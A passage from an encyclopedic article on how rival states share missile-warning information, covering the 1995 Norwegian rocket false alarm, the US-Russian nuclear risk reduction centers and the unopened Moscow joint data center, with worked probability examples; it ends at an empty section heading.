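# Joint early-warning centers and shared threat assessments between rival states

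## Why rivals would share warning of attack

Early warning is the detection of an attack or an accident, or of signs that one is coming, in time to act on it. For most of the nuclear age it has relied on radars and satellites that watch for missiles, and each nuclear power has built and guarded its own. Occasionally, states preparing for war against each other have agreed to share some of their warning information. Washington and Moscow have gone furthest, and other governments have applied the idea to border zones, nuclear tests and, most recently, accidents involving artificial intelligence.

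Rivals would share warnings mainly because warning systems sometimes give false alarms. A government that believes a false alarm may start a war in response.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On the morning of 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off Norway's northwest coast, to study the northern lights. Norway's foreign ministry had written to Russia and other neighboring countries on 21 December that the launch would take place between 15 January and 10 February, depending on conditions. According to a Washington Post report by David Hoffman, which US Senator Roberts later placed in the Congressional Record (Roberts 1998, *NATO Expansion*), the letter got lost in the Russian bureaucracy and never reached the radar crews, who had received such notices in the past. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was bigger than any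 of the 607 scientific rockets Norway had launched since 1962.

A radar on the Kola peninsula, in Russia's far northwest, detected the rocket. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out why it resembled a Trident, the missile that American submarines carry. The rocket's first two stages fell away below the radar's horizon. The third also burned out below the horizon, but its momentum carried it up into view, where it trailed the rocket at about the speed and distance of a Trident's spent first stage. The fourth stage then climbed much as a Trident does on its second stage, and the rocket shed its nosecone at about the height and speed a Trident would.

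Although the research rocket that Norway launched in January 1995 was flying away from Russia, it crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. Nuclear explosions high above that point could have blinded Russian radars ahead of a larger attack. Forden and his co-authors think the radar computers would almost certainly raise an alarm on such a pattern.

Accounts differ on how far the alarm travelled. In Hoffman's version, it went from the radar operators to a duty general and then to the three briefcases that the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff can use to give permission to launch, and Boris Yeltsin, then president, conferred by telephone while the rocket flew. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his briefcase for the first time. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who studied Russian nuclear command, gave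 much the same account in the Frontline television interview *Bruce Blair*. He added that Moscow ordered its strategic forces to raise their combat readiness but did not send mobile missiles out of their garages or put warheads on bombers. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), which collects accounts from witnesses and analysts, includes one from the former Russian diplomat Nikolai Sokov. He also says the alarm reached the briefcase, but reports that it never reached the launch crews at missile bases.

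The newest expert account, Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), is more skeptical. It finds no disinterested and knowledgeable source who confirms that anyone activated the briefcases that day, and some evidence that officials demonstrated the device to Yeltsin the next day. An article Podvig co-wrote in 2000 had Yeltsin directly involved in assessing the alarm. Podvig's footnote for the demonstration cites a 2014 message from Blair, who had earlier told Frontline that the General Staff activated the briefcase during the alarm itself. Russian journalists suspected a performance from the start, and *Kommersant* suggested within two days that Moscow, its military reputation damaged by the war in Chechnya, found the rocket a convenient reminder of its nuclear strength. Russia has never released official details, so the question remains open, but the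 briefcase story depends heavily on the word of a president who had a reason to embellish it.

Experts disagree about how close Russia came to launching. Peter Pry, a former CIA officer, called the episode "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", and *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) described it as perhaps one of the closest nuclear calls so far. Blair's argument is that Russian procedure allows ten minutes to detect an attack, assess it and decide on retaliation, and that the confusion lasted for perhaps eight of them. Vladimir Dvorkin, who headed a Russian military research institute, saw no danger at all.

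Podvig uses the same procedures to argue against the alarmed reading. At most, he argues, Yeltsin could have issued the preliminary command, which makes the system physically able to carry a launch order but is not itself an order. Standard practice would then have been to wait for nuclear detonations on Russian soil. Podvig told Russia Matters that he would rank the incident at 3 out of 10. His argument seems the stronger one, since it holds even if the briefcase did open. It is less reassuring about the present, because Russia's published doctrine since 2020 has explicitly allowed nuclear use on receipt of reliable data that missiles are on their way, although Podvig thinks that the basic operations have probably not changed.

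### What a second source does

The 1995 alarm was one of many false alarms. In November 1979 American missile crews received warning of a massive Soviet strike because someone had loaded a training tape into a computer at the Cheyenne Mountain command center in Colorado. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran his combat computer in training mode for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. An alarm of a missile attack from China went to every higher command center, and the army command canceled it about seven minutes before projected impact.

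A separate source of information ended the American alarm. According to Forden and colleagues, US leaders checked the raw data from their early-warning satellites, which showed no launch. Russia probably had similar help in 1995. Its satellites were watching the American land-based missile fields and would have shown that no missiles had left them. But Russia had no reliable way to see submarine launches in the Atlantic and Pacific, which may be why its leaders reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

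American satellites, by contrast, could see launches from almost anywhere on earth. The United States knew it had fired no Tridents, and Norway knew what its rocket was for. Both facts were private information, meaning something that one side knows about its own forces or intentions and the other does not. Each country would have gained by getting its information to the Russian command in time. The basic motive for sharing is that a state that is not attacking wants its rival to know it.

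Rivals have shared warnings in three ways. The first is a message channel, a permanent line on which each side sends the other agreed notices but cannot see the other's sensors. On 11 September 2001, Washington used the line between the US and Russian nuclear risk reduction centers to tell Moscow that the raised US military alert was not directed at Russia. The second is pooled data, sensor readings that both sides can see and that each interprets for itself. The US and Russia agreed in 2000 to set up a missile-warning center in Moscow that would have worked this way, but it never opened. The third is a joint assessment, a single written judgment about a danger on which experts or officials of rival states agree. In 2009, for example, American and Russian specialists published a joint study of Iran's nuclear and missile programs.

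In 1995, the Russian radar crews had not received Norway's notice of the rocket launch. Shared sensor data would have helped less to identify the rocket, because American sensors would have seen it too, though they could have shown that no other missile was in the air. Norway had not asked for a reply to its letter, so it had no way of knowing that the notice had gone astray. It changed its notification procedures afterwards. When it launched a similar rocket four years later, Russia announced matter-of-factly that early-warning sensors had detected the launch and confirmed that it posed no threat, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute.

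### What one alarm is worth

A worked example shows how much a rival's data can add, and when it adds nothing. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, that a country's sensors detect 95 percent of attacks, and that they raise a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. An alarm sounds. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that the attack is real:

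P(attack | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0094

or about 0.9 percent. The result is easier to see as a count. In ten million such days there are 100 attacks, of which the sensors catch 95, and there are about 10,000 false alarms. Only 95 of the roughly 10,095 alarms are real. The sensors are good, but attacks are so rare that false alarms swamp the true ones.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), an analysis of more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, found these officials overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. An official with that bias would probably take an alarm too seriously, although two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance.

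Some operators have reasoned well by instinct. In September 1983 Soviet satellites signalled the launch of several American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false. By his own account, as Podvig summarizes it, he thought an attack out of the blue unlikely even in that tense autumn, he did not expect a real one to consist of a few missiles, and he knew that the system was new and prone to error. These reasons correspond to the starting chance of an attack, the fit of the evidence, and the false-alarm rate in the calculation above. Soviet operators generally distrusted their equipment, which protected them against false alarms but would have served them badly in a real attack.

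The home state could also receive a live feed from the rival's own sensors. Assuming these also detect 95 percent of launches and their faults are independent of the home system's, an honest feed would miss only about 5 of the 95 real attacks and would show no launch in nearly all of the 10,000 false alarms. If the alarm sounded but the feed showed no launch, the chance of attack would therefore fall to about 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,100.

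The independence of a rival's warning system matters as much as the rival's honesty. Two systems with the same weakness tend to fail together, and the second then confirms the first one's error. Forden and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union added a second fleet of warning satellites in a different orbit partly because reflected sunlight was much less likely to fool both fleets at once.

But a rival that really was attacking would have every reason to replace the feed with a picture of an empty sky. If the receiving government is sure that an attacker would do this, it should expect a quiet screen whether or not an attack is under way, so seeing one leaves the chance of attack at about 0.9 percent. Weaker suspicion also makes a quiet screen less reassuring, though to a lesser degree. The table shows the same calculation for an ordinary day and for a crisis in which the starting chance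 of attack has risen to 1 in 1,000.

| What the government sees | Ordinary day (1 in 100,000) | Crisis (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, no feed | 0.9% | 49% |
| Alarm, feed shows no launch, feed certainly honest | 0.05% | 4.5% |
| Alarm, feed shows no launch, 1 chance in 10 that an attacker would falsify it | 0.14% | 12% |
| Alarm, feed shows no launch, attacker certain to falsify it | 0.9% | 49% |

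Blair and his critics largely agree that a false alarm is more dangerous in a crisis, and the crisis column supports this. Blair told Frontline that the Norwegian incident was less dangerous because politics was calm, and that the same event would have been far more dangerous during a domestic or international crisis. In the example, when the starting chance of attack is a hundred times higher, an alarm that a government could reasonably dismiss becomes about as likely to be real as false. A trustworthy feed would be most valuable in a crisis, when a government is also least likely to trust it.

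### Accidents, third parties and the rival itself

A rival's data helps a state recognize false alarms caused by sensor faults or training tapes. It also helps with accidents, because the side that suffered one usually wants the other to recognize it as an accident. It can help when the suspected attacker is a third party. If Soviet commanders had been able to check the 1978 alarm about a Chinese launch against American satellite data, data showing no launch would have been credible evidence, since the United States was not the suspected attacker. When the rival itself is the suspected attacker, its data helps only if the rival cannot falsify it.

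In 1998 the Congressional Budget Office considered sending Russia data from US early-warning satellites over a dedicated telephone line, at a cost of roughly $5 million over the first five years. The data would first pass through a filter to hide any weaknesses in the satellites. Forden and colleagues asked whether Russian leaders would believe that the United States would send accurate information if it did launch a surprise attack. The filter makes this problem worse, because a sender that routinely edits a feed can easily fake it. Yet raw data would reveal more about what the satellites can and cannot see, which militaries guard closely. Russian specialists, in turn, worried that the Americans would use a joint center in Moscow to study the gaps in Russian warning while doing little to close them.

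Forden and his co-authors listed several ways around the trust problem. Washington could pay to launch seven early-warning satellites that Russia had built and left on the ground, which the Budget Office priced at about $200 million, or help build radars to cover the Atlantic and Pacific gaps. Russia would then have its own warning data and would not have to trust anyone else's. Another proposal was to put video monitors at both countries' missile fields. This would have been cheap, but it could not easily extend to submarines, and what the Russian radar detected in 1995 looked like a submarine missile.

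## The nuclear risk reduction centers

A message channel requires much less trust than a shared sensor feed because each side keeps its sensor data private. The United States and Russia have run such a channel since 1988 through their nuclear risk reduction centers (NRRCs). The American center belongs to the State Department and the Russian one to the Ministry of Defense. Their staff exchange notifications, which are messages in a set format about events such as a planned missile launch, a bomber exercise or an inspection.

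### From crisis center to message line

The idea came from a working group in the US Congress led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the group's 1983 interim report proposed centers whose staff would watch around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident, tell the other side about actions it might misread, stay in close contact during an act of nuclear terrorism, and hold a regular dialogue on nuclear doctrines and forces. All of these exchanges would be voluntary. The State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012) instead dates the idea to a 1982 proposal for "crisis control centers" in the two capitals.

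Events in the autumn of 1983 helped the senators' case. The Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet satellites gave the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed, and Moscow raised the readiness of its forces during a NATO nuclear exercise. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in November 1985 to have experts study the proposal. The experts met twice in 1986, formal negotiations took three days in 1987, and the two foreign ministers signed the agreement on 15 September of that year.

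The 1987 agreement, reproduced on the State Department's website, is modest. Each government runs its own center with its own staff. The first protocol lists only two kinds of notification, both for missile launches that agreements of 1971 and 1972 already covered. It has no provision for talks on doctrine or for handling terrorism. According to the State Department's commentary, the centers have no crisis-management role and do not replace the hot line between heads of government.

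Accounts differ on who narrowed the plan. Some American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of shrinking it to limit Congress's influence on the negotiations. Gottemoeller and Zhukov, however, cite CIA reports that the American delegation proposed "various roles" for the centers, including notice of military exercises, and that the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping them to nuclear matters. Both accounts could be true, because a notice of an exercise is still only a notice, and nothing in the reports as Gottemoeller and Zhukov summarize them suggests that the Americans pressed for talks on doctrine. The reports are also one government's record of its own negotiation. They are fair evidence that Moscow blocked a wider range of notices, but weak evidence about who dropped the rest of the plan.

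Some supporters of the original plan had expected little more. Barry Blechman and Michael Krepon, both members of the working group, wrote in 1986 that most of the centers' work would be technical and would take place before any crisis.

The governments can add to the list of notifications whenever they reach a new agreement, and either one may send any other message "as a display of good will". The agreement that created the centers has no end date, and either government must give twelve months' notice to leave. The centers therefore do not depend on any one arms treaty remaining in force.

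### How a notification travels

Negotiators settle in advance which events require a notification, how early it must arrive and what it must contain. For example, the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990), in force since January of that year, requires each side to give at least 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise with heavy bombers in each calendar year. Because the rules are fixed, Gottemoeller and Zhukov call the messages in essence preauthorized. No senior official has to decide, when tensions are high, whether to contact the other side.

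When such an event approaches, officers on the American center's 24-hour watch prepare the text and coordinate it with the agencies concerned. Under the 1987 rules, operators in the two capitals first arrange the transmission over the orderwire, a typed exchange that runs on the same link as the messages and is printed in full. Washington then sends its messages in English, Moscow sends its messages in Russian, and the receiving side translates them. In Washington, the watch officers translate incoming notifications immediately and pass them to the agencies that need them.

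The centers first used fax machines of the same make and model, connected by two satellite circuits. Devices at each end scrambled the messages with random data from floppy disks, and each government supplied the keys through its embassy. Scanned files replaced faxes in the 1990s. Time reported after a 2023 visit that the American center had two backup sites and lines running through both satellites and undersea cables.

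Operators also contact each other every two hours to test the line, roughly 4,400 times a year. That is about twice the number of messages the two countries exchanged in 2022 under New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons.

Such frequent testing has a good reason, which the worked example in the previous section can show if it includes missile tests. Keep the invented figures for an ordinary day and suppose that the rival also test-fires ten missiles a year. On any day the chance of an alarm caused by a test is then about 0.026, against 0.001 for a false alarm and 0.0000095 for a real attack that the sensors detect. If nobody sends notifications:

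P(attack | alarm) = 0.0000095 ÷ (0.0000095 + 0.001 + 0.026) ≈ 0.00035

or 0.035 percent. The crews would face about ten alarms a year, nearly all of them tests. With reliable notifications they can set the tests aside, and an unexplained alarm comes only about once in three years. But the chance that this alarm is an attack is back at 0.9 percent, some 27 times higher. If one notification in a hundred goes astray, the figure is still about 0.75 percent. So a system of notifications cuts the number of alarms and makes each missing notification more dangerous. The Russian radar crews of 1995 were in this position, since they had received Norway's notices in earlier years.

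A government planning an attack would gain little by sending a false notification, provided the notification gives a launch area, a time and a direction, because the other side's sensors can check all three. For example, notice of a single test from California would not explain a hundred missiles launched from the northern plains.

### What the messages contain

The centers began work on 1 April 1988 and had exchanged 1,800 treaty messages by the end of that year. Almost all concerned the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which both countries were destroying a whole class of missiles. In 1991 the American center also joined a European network for notices about conventional forces. Today it exchanges messages with more than 50 countries on nuclear, chemical, conventional and cyber matters, which is why it was renamed the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in 2021. Russia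 also uses its center for notices under border agreements with China and three Central Asian states.

Under New START, signed in 2010, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about matters such as missile launches, bomber flights, inspections, and the building and scrapping of weapons. The American center's director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov the yearly figures.

| Year | New START notifications from Russia | New START notifications to Russia | Total |
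|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,035 | 1,172 | 2,207 |
| 2018 | 941 | 1,479 | 2,420 |
| 2019 | 854 | 1,514 | 2,368 |
| 2020 | 825 | 1,295 | 2,120 |
| 2021 | 677 | 1,027 | 1,704 |
| 2022 | 891 | 1,182 | 2,073 |

Russia sent more notifications in 2022, the year it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, than in either 2020 or 2021. The pandemic had reduced the totals for those two years, but the 2022 figure still shows that the U.S. and Russian militaries could keep up a detailed exchange while their governments were close to conflict.

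New START accounted for about two in five of the American center's messages in 2022, and most of the others were European reports on conventional forces. Very few messages fall outside the treaties, with service and miscellaneous messages totaling 76 in six years. The notices most relevant to false alarms are those sent under the 1988 US–Soviet agreement on ballistic missile launches, but the data do not count them separately, so their number is unknown.

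### Messages that no treaty required

On 11 September 2001 the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the middle step of its five-step alert scale. The attack on the Pentagon had cut the usual link between the two militaries, and Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the risk reduction center instead. His message reported the new alert level and continued: "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations." (The State Department's history of the center wrongly has American forces moving to their highest alert level.)

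This is the best-known use of the line, and a framed copy of the message hangs in the American center. The message's effect is harder to judge. A government preparing an attack would also say its alert was aimed at someone else, so the message alone could prove little. Moscow could believe it because the reason for the alert was on television. Vladimir Putin was also the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush, so the Russian leadership had another way to learn what the Americans were doing, and Time's description of the line as the only one left standing seems too strong.

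Russia used its center in an unusual way in November 2024, when it warned the United States before firing a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia pre-notified US of Oreshnik missile strike before attack on Dnipro* quotes a Pentagon spokeswoman confirming that a brief warning came through nuclear risk reduction channels. The Kremlin said the warning came 30 minutes before launch. TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says* cites the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, as saying that no agreement covered a missile of this range. He called the warning both automatic and responsible. It is hard to see how it could fully be both, because if a system sent it without anyone deciding to, the credit belongs to whoever set up the system.

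Russia sent the message because it was attacking Ukraine and did not want Washington to mistake the missile for the start of something larger. It may also have meant the message to frighten, since it drew attention to a new weapon. The United States did not depend on the message for warning. The Pentagon had been briefing Ukraine for days about a possible attack, according to Janes, a defense publisher.

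### After New START

Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and said it would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. It stopped sending the treaty's notifications and admitting inspectors but promised to respect the limits on weapons. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?*, quotes an American assessment, made with "high confidence", that Russia did not exceed those limits on a large scale. The United States kept sending its own notifications until June 2023, hoping Russia would return.

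The centers then exchanged far less information. American officials told Time that Russian notifications would probably fall below a tenth of their 2019 number. The centers still made contact every two hours and exchanged service messages and launch notices.

The part that survived was the most useful against false alarms. The lost notices, such as those reporting that a bomber has moved to another base or that a factory has finished a missile, help a rival keep an accurate picture of the other side's forces over months and years, but they do little to help a radar crew judge an alarm. William Alberque of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, told Time that the loss raised the risk of both accidental conflict and arms races. Given what the lost notices were useful for, his warning about arms races is the stronger of the two. Gottemoeller, the chief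 American negotiator of New START, told the magazine that the United States does not rely on notifications alone to follow Russian forces but had certainly lost something.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Donald Trump called this a good idea but that his government did not formally answer before the treaty lapsed. On the day it expired, the two governments agreed to resume high-level military talks, which they had suspended shortly before the invasion of Ukraine. On 11 February, Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did.

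The expiry changed little for the centers, because Russia had already stopped sending New START messages three years earlier. The 1988 launch agreement is not tied to the treaty's end date. On 4 March 2026 the United States test-fired a Minuteman III, its land-based long-range missile, from California. A reporter asked Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, whether Washington had given notice, and he replied that the 1988 agreement "is working". *Moscow admits* (2026), from the Serbian broadcaster B92, treats this as a yes, though he did not quite say so. In August the Russian foreign ministry said that it sends launch notices to the United States on a mutual basis, and in November the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) recorded Russian officials' continuing commitment to these notices.

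Officials give no figures to support these assurances, but the assurances are believable because each side tracks the other's launches and would know at once if a notice did not arrive.

### China and the wider effort

The other nuclear powers have more limited arrangements. India and Pakistan have a launch-notification agreement, as do Russia and China. The 145 member countries of the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002, are asked to give notice of missile and space launches. China has not joined, and it has no regular launch-notification agreement with the United States.

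In 2023 the White House proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the P5) notify one another of launches. The P5 are also the five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes. The second Trump administration took up the idea and also proposed a P5 communication line for nuclear crises. In May 2026 the State Department said these proposals "have not yet gained consensus".

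Two months later, China provided an example of the problem when one of its nuclear submarines fired a long-range missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific on 6 July. *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean* (Khaliq and Gokce, 2026) reports that the Chinese navy called the test routine and said it had informed the relevant countries in advance. New Zealand said the notice came two hours before the launch. An American official quoted in The Straits Times' *China gave little notice, detail to US before July 6 missile test* said China gave a few hours' notice without enough detail, well below the standard of the other four powers.

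China did give notice, and the dispute is about how much is enough. Two hours is plenty of time to keep a warning center from mistaking a test for an attack, if the message arrives and identifies the launch. Russia's notice of the Oreshnik was even shorter. Longer notice serves other purposes, such as clearing ships and aircraft from the area and discovering that a message has gone to the wrong office. For a radar crew, the missing detail is probably the more serious problem, because without a launch area and a direction the crew cannot match the missile on its screen to the notice.

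On 11 August the United States and 40 other countries appealed to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva, for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches (Mission Norway, *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, 2026). The notice should include the class of missile, the time window, the launch area and the planned direction. This is stricter than the Hague Code, which sets no clear deadline, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). The consortium, a network of European research institutes, also notes that every country that signed the appeal already belonged to the Code.

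The appeal was meant to persuade China and Russia, but both rejected it. China's ambassador called it political and said that China's past notices had been voluntary and created no obligation. Russia's foreign ministry called it legally unsound and, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026), said that it did not consider the appeal addressed to it, given its existing exchange with Washington.

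Gottemoeller and Zhukov had anticipated some of this difficulty. They write that Chinese officials are not used to routine communications without constant oversight from their superiors. They suggest starting with briefings, then having Russia and China show the other three powers the format of their own launch notices, which probably resembles the American–Russian one. The suggestion is sensible because it would build on something Beijing already does.

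H.R. 8086, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would write the American center into law and have it report to the under secretary of state for arms control. A statute would make it harder for a later administration to close the center or neglect it.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that their countries would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". According to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the declaration gave no time frame for the dialogue and included no plan for arms-control talks. Putin said afterwards that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Even so, regular three-way talks on nuclear risk would be closer to what Nunn and Warner wanted in 1983 than anything in the 1987 agreement. Launch notices would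 be an obvious first subject, since two of the three pairs of countries already exchange them.

### Evidence that the centers reduce risk

Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the centers have reduced the risk of miscalculation and misunderstanding, but they admit there is "little public evidence" that the centers are the reason no accidental escalation has taken place. This weakens their argument more than they allow. No nuclear war broke out between 1945 and 1988 either, before the centers existed, so the peace since then is only weak evidence that the centers work.

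Their positive case depends on a contrast between the message of September 2001 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995. They think it fair to assume that in 1995 a notice sent through the Russian center would have reached the right people. That is plausible, because the center is in the same ministry as the radar crews. But the center had been open for almost seven years by then, and it did not help because Norway was not using it. The 1995 case is good evidence that a lost notice is dangerous, but weaker evidence for the centers. Nothing shows that Russian commanders were about to misread the American alert in 2001.

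It is unclear from recent years whether the centers' notifications reduce nuclear risk. Washington responded to Putin's nuclear threats in 2022 by postponing a missile test and keeping its own alert level unchanged, and the two militaries kept an emergency line open throughout the war. Any of these steps could have helped prevent a misunderstanding. Notifications collapsed after 2023, but the war was changing the danger at the same time, so the effect of the collapse is hard to isolate.

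Gottemoeller once headed the State Department bureau that the center belongs to, and much of the paper's information about the center's operations comes from interviews with its director. An outside assessment would therefore be useful, though these ties are no reason to doubt the figures.

The figures do establish that the line is reliable. Messages go out, someone receives them, and the line has survived the end of the treaty that supplied most of its US–Russian traffic. On the invented numbers above, reliability matters a great deal, because one lost notice can undo the reassurance that hundreds of others have built up. Gottemoeller and Zhukov propose measuring how quickly staff translate messages and send them on to other agencies, and they concede that any reduction in risk depends on who reads the messages and how they react. The most useful records would be those of the American and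 Russian warning centers, which could show how often the crew on duty already had the right notification when a missile appeared on its screens.

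## The missile-warning center that was agreed but never opened

Advance notice of a missile test lets a radar crew identify the launch as a test when it appears on screen. When an alarm sounds without such notice, the crew has to find out whether there is a missile at all, and the rival's satellite data might settle the question. American and Russian officers watched satellite data together in Colorado for about four weeks around New Year 2000. Their governments also agreed to do so permanently at a Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) in a former kindergarten in Moscow, but the center never opened.

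### The Colorado watch

Both projects go back to a Moscow summit on 2 September 1998, where Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised to share information on missile launches. Clinton was heading for impeachment, and Yeltsin's health and authority were failing. Steinbruner recalls in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* (2001) that officials on both sides had done very little to prepare the agreement. The essay grew out of a study group at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

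Edward Warner, the assistant secretary of defense who led follow-up talks, explained the plan to reporters in February 1999. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US and Russia Cooperate on 'Millenium Bug' Nuclear Threat* (1999) printed long extracts from his remarks. Data from each country's sensors would flow continuously to a computer display in the other's national command center. Officers of both countries would staff a warning center somewhere in Russia. The two governments would also invite any willing country to join a system for announcing launches beforehand.

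Warner doubted that data would start to flow before the end of 1999. Many older computers stored the year as two digits and might then take 2000 for 1900, a fault known as Y2K. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*, American officials saw virtually no chance that the fault would launch a missile, but they thought a Russian warning satellite might shut down or send false data. At a meeting in Moscow on 18 and 19 February, they therefore offered to set up a temporary room in Colorado with screens showing American data. Garamone (1999), in *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center*, reported for the Pentagon's press service that Russia had agreed, but Warner said that only staff officers had responded, and unofficially.

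NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo on 24 March. Two days later the Russian defense ministry responded by withdrawing from all its Y2K projects with the United States, which halted work meant to reduce the risk of a wrong decision. Earlier that month Vladimir Dvorkin, the Russian general who later saw no danger in the Norwegian rocket alarm, had told reporters that this risk rises with international tension, and had named Yugoslavia as an example.

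Talks resumed in late summer after considerable American prodding, and the two defense ministers signed a new agreement on 13 September. The Y2K early warning center, a room on the second floor of an office building at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado Springs, cost about $8 million, according to Government Executive's *U.S., Russia agree to form Y2K early warning center* (1999). It held clusters of desks with computers, a large video display and a red telephone on a secure line to Russia. Technicians finished testing it in late November, the Arms Control Association reported at the time. According to Steinbruner, eighteen Russian officers took part in the joint work, which ran from 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000. The Washington Times (1999) reported that the plan was to keep watch around the clock from 30 December.

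The screens showed processed data on launches that American radars and satellites had detected. The raw data stayed at Cheyenne Mountain, the main US warning center nearby. *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data* (Kozaryn, 1999) reported that the Americans also promised live information on other events that might cause alarm, such as airspace violations. Washington had originally wanted Russian data on the screens as well, but Moscow refused because the data would have revealed the strengths and weaknesses of its warning system.

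The Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* (2000) reports that nineteen Russian officers were at the center on New Year's Eve. Nobody detected an unexpected missile anywhere in the world, and the surprise of the night was Yeltsin's resignation. The center apparently did use American satellites to observe Russian troops firing three short-range Scud missiles into Chechnya, so the Russian officers could see their own army's launches on American screens.

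Both sides reportedly enjoyed the experience, and American officials said afterwards that it had improved relations between the two militaries. It showed that officers of two rival forces can work in the same room and watch the same screen, but it showed much less about false alarms, since none occurred, and data flowed in only one direction. Russia had also backed away from an earlier proposal to receive American officers in Moscow at the same time. Its defense ministry said that no Americans would be in the control centers of its missile forces that night.

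### What the 2000 agreement promised

Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed the agreement on the permanent center in Moscow on 4 June 2000. Steinbruner thinks they turned to it partly because they were deadlocked over American plans for a national missile defense, which the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow. The agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2000), required each side to report launches that its own warning system detected, with reporting to be introduced in three phases.

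| Phase | Launches that each side would report |
|---|---|
| I | Long-range land-based missiles, submarine missiles and nearly all space rockets belonging to either country |
| II | In addition, either country's other ballistic missiles with a range above 1,500 km or a peak height above 500 km |
| III | In addition, other countries' missiles and space rockets on course to cross or hit either country, and any other foreign launch that might confuse the other side |

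The center might have run for some time without a clear duty to report the kind of launch that had prompted its creation, the 1995 flight of a research rocket. The agreement counted anything that coasts for most of its flight as a ballistic missile, armed or not, so the rocket qualified. NASA had launched it with Norwegian scientists. If the two sides had treated it as American, it would have come under phase II. If they had treated it as Norwegian, it would have come under phase III, as a launch that might confuse the other side. Phase I would have covered it only if they had classed it as a space rocket, which the loose wording perhaps allowed.

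Each report would give the time of launch to the minute, the general type of missile, the place of launch, the direction of flight to the nearest degree, and whether there was one missile or several. It would also give the area and time of impact, if known. Rounding the direction can introduce an error of up to half a degree, which could shift the estimated point of impact by roughly 50 kilometers on a flight of 8,000 kilometers. Recipients could still tell a missile bound for Moscow from one bound for Beijing, but often could not tell an attack on a city from an attack on a missile field outside it.

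The two sides would share "processed" information in "near real time, if possible", without saying which sensor it came from. According to Steinbruner, Russia would have received essentially what the United States already sent to its allies and to regional commands with no direct part in nuclear operations. American officials sincerely saw this as a major gesture of good faith.

A Pentagon official described the room to reporters in June 2000, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center*. Russian data would appear on a Russian display and American data on an American one, and officers from both countries could compare the two. Later, video links would carry the displays to the two national warning centers. This is a weak form of data pooling, because each side would see only what the other reported, not what its sensors had recorded.

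The agreement gave the center 16 American and 81 Russian staff. Each country would supply managers, technicians and twelve watch officers in six crews of two, enough to keep two Americans and two Russians on duty at all hours. The other Russian staff would be fifty security personnel, six kitchen staff, four cleaners and groundskeepers, and two electricians.

One of the center's tasks was the "efficient resolution of possible ambiguous situations", such as a launch that appeared on one display and not on the other. The agreement left the procedures for this to a Joint Commission of senior officers, which could decide only by consensus and would normally meet twice a year. The rule against naming sources would probably have made the task harder, because an American officer explaining why his screen was empty would want to say which satellites were watching.

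The center would also keep a database of launch notices for any country that wished to join. In December 2000 the American and Russian foreign ministers, Madeleine Albright and Igor Ivanov, signed a second memorandum with more detail on these notices and agreed to seek other countries' participation.

### Why the building stayed empty

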